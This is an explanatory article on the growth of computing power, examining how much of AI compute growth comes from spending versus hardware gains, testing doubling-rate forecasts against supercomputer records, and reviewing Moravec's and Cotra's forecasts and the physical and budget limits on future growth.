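All of the growth in AI computing in 2023 came from higher spending, since the average dollar bought slightly less computing in the last quarter of that year than in the first. Better hardware became the main source of growth only when Blackwell chips arrived in large numbers. Over the whole period, three-quarters of the doublings came from spending. That share may be slightly too high, because an earlier version of the sales data, also from Epoch AI, lists only NVIDIA's and Google's chips for 2023 and adds AMD's, Huawei's and Amazon's in 2024.

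Spending matters about as much for the largest clusters. From 2019 to 2025, their hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year and their speed per dollar rose 1.36-fold a year, so higher spending accounted for about two-thirds of their growth in speed. Spending explains even more of the difference between the two record holders. xAI's Colossus cost about $7 billion, 35 times as much as Summit at about $200 million, and is a little over 50 times as fast. This is partly because Summit's owner, a national laboratory, apparently bought its graphics chips at close to half price.

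Spending accounts for an even larger share of the growth in training runs. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train the largest models has grown fivefold a year, while the cost of training them has risen 3.5-fold a year. Training compute per dollar has therefore grown by only about 43 percent a year, and increased spending accounts for nearly 80 percent of the doublings.

If spending on AI chips had stayed constant since 2023, the computing sold each quarter would have doubled about every 21 months, a little more slowly than the 17.7 months implied by the popular summary. But Epoch AI estimates that one developer, Anthropic, increased its spending on computing from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by the largest cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet,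 Meta and Oracle) was on course to exceed the cash from their operations that year.

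## Can a constant doubling rate forecast computing power?

A constant doubling rate forecasts computing power tolerably well over a few years but badly over a few decades. Doubling the record speed of June 2008 every year would have given a forecast of 269 exaFLOP/s for June 2026, 122 times the speed that LineShine reached.

### Testing three rates on past records

Roadrunner took first place with a speed of 1.026 petaFLOP/s, according to TOP500 (2008). Exactly 18 years later, LineShine took first place with 2.198 exaFLOP/s. Doubling Roadrunner's speed every year for 18 years gives a forecast of 1.026 × 2^18 petaFLOP/s, or about 269 exaFLOP/s. The table shows the same calculation for slower rates and for a forecast that starts from the CM-5 in June 1993.

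| Starting point | Doubling time | Forecast for June 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner, 2008 | 1 year | 269 exaFLOP/s | 122 times too high |
| Roadrunner, 2008 | 18 months | 4.2 exaFLOP/s | 1.9 times too high |
| Roadrunner, 2008 | 2 years | 0.53 exaFLOP/s | 4.2 times too low |
| CM-5, 1993 | 1 year | 513 exaFLOP/s | 233 times too high |
| CM-5, 1993 | 18 months | 0.25 exaFLOP/s | 8.8 times too low |
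| CM-5, 1993 | 2 years | 0.0055 exaFLOP/s | 400 times too low |

A forecast that starts in 2008 and assumes doubling every 18 months comes close, but partly by luck. In June 2013 it was too low by a factor of 3.3, because the record had been doubling every year. Growth then slowed so much that by 2026 the forecast was too high.

The table also makes the method look better than it is, because nobody in 2008 could know which rate to pick. A careful forecaster would have measured growth over the previous 15 years, found a doubling every 12.8 months, and predicted 124 exaFLOP/s for 2026. That is 56 times too high, even though growth over those 15 years had been fairly steady.

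Forecasts based on fast growth rates measured over short periods fail sooner. OpenAI found that AI training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. At that rate, it would have grown about 1,500-fold over the next three years. *Transformative AI and Compute* added 28 newer models to the data in 2021, and only three of them had used more compute than AlphaGo Zero, which had used the most in OpenAI's analysis.

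### How large should the error be?

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how wide the margin of error should be on forecasts for technologies whose costs fall roughly exponentially.

The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treats each departure from the line as temporary. After a bad decade, such a forecast expects the technology to return to its old line. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

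y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. The forecast for τ years ahead starts from the latest value and adds τ times the estimated drift. If the estimate of μ comes from the last m yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error is

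K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate but partly cancel. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year instead of cancelling. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon τ equals the length of the data m, and over longer horizons the drift error contributes more to the forecast error.

The two researchers tested the formula by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened next. They began with 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on only six years of prices and extending up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's own volatility to pool the results.

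The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to shocks that come in streaks, with good years tending to follow good years. After they allowed for this, the predicted spread of errors matched the actual spread. Forecasts also improved with more past data, up to 16 years, the most that the researchers could test widely. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, though the difference was not statistically significant for horizons of up to 11 years.

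Computer hardware improved faster than nearly everything else in the data, and its progress was also among the most erratic. The cost of a transistor fell by 39 percent a year, with μ = −0.50 and K = 0.24 over 38 years of data. Putting those values into the full formula, streaks included, gives these forecasts for the number of transistors that a dollar buys:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range with about 95% probability |
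|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.0 to 2.7 |
| 5 | 12-fold | 2.7 to 55 |
| 10 | 150-fold | 15 to 1,500 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 590 to 820,000 |

The same reasoning applies to the 2008 forecast. On the June lists from 1993 to 2008, the natural logarithm of the record speed rose by an average of 0.65 a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. For a forecast 18 years ahead based on 15 years of data, even the simple formula gives a typical error of about 44-fold, so a 56-fold miss is unremarkable. The formula probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because the record stays flat for a while and then jumps, so its yearly changes vary more than the underlying progress does. But a forecast that can easily be wrong by a factor of 44 is of little use for planning.

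Farmer and Lafond did not model sudden changes of trend, such as the one in 2013, but they think the error margins allow for them because their data contain several. They don't claim that extrapolation is the best possible method, and they expect that adding data on production or research spending would improve it.

### Time or cumulative production?

A doubling time makes progress depend on the calendar. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that cost depends on how much an industry has made so far, because people learn by making things. The two ideas give different formulas:

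cost = B × e^(−at), if time drives progress

cost = B × x^(−w), if cumulative production x drives it

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast the costs of 62 technologies with six proposed laws of technological progress. Wright's law forecast best. The law based on time alone was close behind, and the difference was at the edge of statistical significance. A law from Nordhaus that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the final comparison.

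The two laws nearly tie because cumulative production had itself grown exponentially, as x = A × e^(gt), in almost every industry in the data. Substituting this into Wright's law gives the calendar law, with a = w × g. While production keeps growing at a steady rate, the two laws make the same prediction, so nobody can tell which is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared their errors and found that they usually had the same sign and a similar size.

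Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, and the calendar law, which ties it to time, give different forecasts when production growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose that cumulative production doubles every year and the cost of computing halves every two years. Each doubling of production then cuts the cost by 29 percent. If cumulative production slows to one doubling every two years, Wright's law predicts that the cost will take four years to halve, while the calendar law still predicts two. Under Wright's law, the recent surge in AI chip sales should have brought faster price cuts, but estimates of computing per dollar are too uncertain to show whether it did.

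Errors also varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one law to another.

### Moravec's dates for matching the brain

Some people have used doubling rates to predict when hardware will be as powerful as a human brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the power needed from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

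Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. He rated IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as equivalent to 3 million MIPS when it played chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction.

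Moravec expected supercomputers to pass the target of 100 million MIPS within about a decade and home computers to reach it before 2030. The date for home computers depends heavily on the doubling time. By his account, an AI or robotics program typically had 500 MIPS available in 1998, which is 17.6 doublings short of the target. Doubling every year would have reached it by 2015, doubling every 18 months by 2024, and doubling every two years by 2033. Moravec thought performance was doubling every 12 months at the time, so his forecast for home computers was more cautious than that rate implied.

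The supercomputer forecast came true on time, as Roadrunner reached 10^15 calculations per second in 2008, ten times the target of 10^14. The home computer forecast has come true only for graphics cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022, delivers about 2 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second per $1,000, and AMD's RX 7600 falls just short of the target with 32-bit numbers. The main processor of a good desktop in 2024 had a peak of about 2 × 10^12 operations per second at 64 bits, roughly a fiftieth of the target. Moravec rated Deep Blue at only 1,000 MIPS for general work, so he might not have accepted a graphics card's peak speed as a match for the brain.

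Hardware met an earlier forecast ahead of schedule. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec put the requirement at 10 trillion operations per second and expected it in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. By June 2008, nearly that speed was only enough for last place on the TOP500 list, and by 2023 a $270 graphics card was twice as fast as the requirement. The 1998 target was ten times higher, which left much less margin in the personal computer forecast, although a factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings.

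### Cotra's price of computing

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a more detailed forecast of when it would become affordable to train "transformative" AI. By this she meant AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, her framework treats computing as a key bottleneck. It uses six "biological anchors" to guess how much computing the training would take. One is the computing a human brain does in a lifetime, and another is all the computing done by animal brains over the course of evolution. The guesses span more than 20 orders of magnitude.

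Cotra then estimated how fast the price of computing, the efficiency of AI algorithms, and developers' spending would change. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, she spent little time on these trends compared with the anchors.

For hardware, she assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years. That was a little pessimistic, given the measured doubling times of 1.7 to 2.3 years for AI chips and clusters. She forecast 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar for 2025, counted over the working life of the hardware. Over three years at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 provides 1.2 × 10^18 operations per dollar, three times her figure. Google's newer Ironwood chip, at the price reported for Anthropic's order, would provide about nine times her figure. Including the costs of electricity and buildings would narrow the gap, so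 her forecast was too low by a single-digit factor.

Even so, Cotra's central estimate of the date, in the 2050s, looked much too late to most forecasters by 2026. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, attributes most of the error to underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had assumed that AI training would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, while the later estimate was 200 percent. Her main evidence was a study of image-recognition programs, where the computing needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, a pace she then adjusted downwards.

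She and Tom Davidson, who revised the model in 2023, expected computing and algorithms combined to improve 3.6-fold a year. The later data showed 10.7-fold growth. Covering 12 orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version, its forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research had pointed out that the model also gave too narrow a range of dates, because it used single values for the price and efficiency trends. Farmer and Lafond's formula supports his criticism, because even a small uncertainty about a yearly rate becomes very large after 30 years.

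### Does a date for hardware give a date for AI?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that this style of forecast is mistaken, because the computing AI needs depends on what its designers know. Evolution found one way to build an intelligent system, and the brain's computing power reflects that design. A different design might need far more or far less. On this view, a correct forecast of when a computer will match the brain doesn't tell us when human-level AI will arrive, because nobody knows when someone will find a suitable method.

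Readers first defended Moravec. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought Yudkowsky had misread the 1988 book by treating its date for a powerful enough supercomputer as a date for AI. The writer Gwern Branwen added that Moravec thought AI would need cheap hardware first and then more time for research. But another reader pointed to a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", and readers disagreed about whether it referred to intelligent machines or only to their hardware.

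The more important reply, from the researcher Carl Shulman, was that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of AI researchers by only a few, so computing power is the largest source of change and deserves the most attention in a forecast. He also argued that much progress in software depends on hardware, since researchers with more computing power can run more experiments and use methods that were previously too slow.

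Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, asked whether any amount of computing power could make a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Mark Xu answered that each method has a range in which extra computing power helps, and that new methods mostly extend this range, so a steady trend could continue across several methods. Kosoy found it suspicious that the relation between computing power and performance would stay smooth when the methods change so much.

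Christiano's chess experiments show why it is hard to settle whether hardware or software matters more. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware and the old software, they would have needed far less than a thousandth of that budget, which suggests that hardware matters more. But software matters more for reaching the playing strength of 2015, because the old programs gain so little from extra computing power that no realistic amount would be enough.

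Later evidence partly supports both sides. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that AI improved mainly through more computing and better use of it, without the change of paradigm that Yudkowsky had expected, which favours Cotra's approach. But Yudkowsky was right that her forecast was too late. It was off by about two decades even though her hardware figures were fairly accurate, so an accurate hardware forecast was clearly not enough to get the date right.

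### Limits that a constant rate ignores

An exponential formula has no upper limit, while transistors, energy and budgets all do.

**Transistor size.** The chips that entered mass production around 2025 are called "2 nanometre" chips, but such names no longer describe any real dimension. The closest wires on these chips are still roughly 20 nanometres apart. Silicon's crystal pattern repeats every 0.54 nanometres, so shrinking the spacing to one repeat would multiply density by about 1,400, or a little over ten doublings. At one doubling every two years, that would take about 21 years. Flat chips reach their practical limit well before that point, because electrons leak through barriers only a few atoms thick.

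**Energy per bit.** The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

With Boltzmann's constant k = 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin and a temperature T of 300 kelvin (27 °C), the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Cooling the chip reduces T, but running the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as this saves.

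El Capitan does 60.94 billion calculations per second for each watt, according to TOP500 (2026), so each calculation takes 1.6 × 10^−11 joules. That is enough energy to erase 5.7 billion bits at Landauer's minimum. A 64-bit multiplication needs thousands of one-bit steps, so 10,000 erasures per calculation is a reasonable guess. On that guess, El Capitan uses about 570,000 times the minimum energy, and its efficiency could double 19 more times before reaching it.

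Ordinary circuits can't work that close to the limit, because random heat would keep flipping their switches. If they need 100 times the minimum energy to be reliable, about 12 doublings in efficiency remain. Those doublings would last more than 30 years at the recent pace of one every 33 months, but they would run out before 2040 if efficiency had to double every year.

**Electricity.** Until then, computing power can grow faster than efficiency only if machines use more electricity. If the record doubled every year from LineShine onwards and efficiency doubled every 33 months, power consumption would double every 19 months. It would rise from 42 megawatts to about 3.5 terawatts, roughly the world's average electricity output today, in the early 2050s. The power used by the largest AI clusters has been doubling every year. At that pace, it would grow from the 300 megawatts of Colossus in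 March 2025 to 3.5 terawatts in 2038.

In late 2025, buyers were spending $240 billion a year on AI chips, about 0.2 percent of world economic output. If that spending kept growing 1.56-fold a year, as it did in 2025, while the world economy grew 3 percent a year, chip spending would reach 1 percent of world output around the end of 2029, 10 percent in 2035 and 100 percent by about 2040.

Cotra's model capped the cost of the largest training run at 1 percent of the output of the leading economy, which is now about $300 billion for the United States. A government that saw AI as a military necessity might spend more, but raising the cap tenfold would add only 3.3 doublings.

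The spending limit will probably slow growth before the physical limits do. Once spending on chips grows no faster than the economy, the amount of computing sold can grow only about as fast as computing per dollar. At the rates measured since 2019, the amount sold would then double every 20 to 25 months, compared with about every nine months now.

### The case for continued growth

People have predicted the end of progress in chips many times. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers gave many reasons why they could not get much smaller. The details were approaching the wavelength of the light used to print them, heat was building up, and radiation made small memory cells lose their contents. Chip makers solved all these problems, often with methods that had existed in research laboratories for years. Similar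 warnings appeared in 1996, when details were approaching 0.1 micrometres and a new factory cost about a billion dollars. Moravec saw the expensive factories as a sign of fierce competition in a large market.

He was right that progress would continue but mostly wrong about how. He expected existing techniques to last about another decade before components based on quantum interference began to replace them. Instead, silicon transistors have lasted, in new shapes, for nearly three decades since he wrote. The warnings about heat also proved partly correct, once clock rates stalled.

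Several current ideas could provide further doublings:

- **Stacking.** Chip makers can place transistors on top of one another instead of shrinking them. Two layers give one doubling in density and four layers give two, but heat has to escape from the lower layers. Stacking memory on top of processors also shortens the distance that data must travel, which saves energy.
- **Thinner materials.** A sheet of molybdenum disulphide can be three atoms thick. The gate can control such a thin channel better than one made of silicon, so the transistor leaks less when it is very small. Manufacturers still need to make these sheets with few enough flaws to build billions of working transistors.
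- **Light.** Optical links can carry data between chips with less energy than long copper wires. Using light for the arithmetic itself is harder, because converting signals to and from electrical form uses energy too.
- **Reversible computing.** Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A circuit that can run its steps backwards keeps the information and can in principle recover most of the energy. It has to switch slowly to do so and needs extra components, so it would suit work that can be spread across many slow processors.

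Quantum computers could solve certain problems in far fewer steps, but they don't speed up ordinary arithmetic, so counting their operations alongside FLOP/s would mean little.

Farmer and Lafond's results give some reason for optimism, because trends in their data often continued even though no forecaster knew which invention would sustain them. New transistor designs also take a long time to reach the market. Digh Hisamoto and colleagues at Hitachi reported the first upright "fin" transistor in 1989, but Intel did not begin selling chips that used the idea until 2012. Whatever raises computing power in the late 2030s has therefore probably already worked in a laboratory, though this gives little indication of how fast it will improve.
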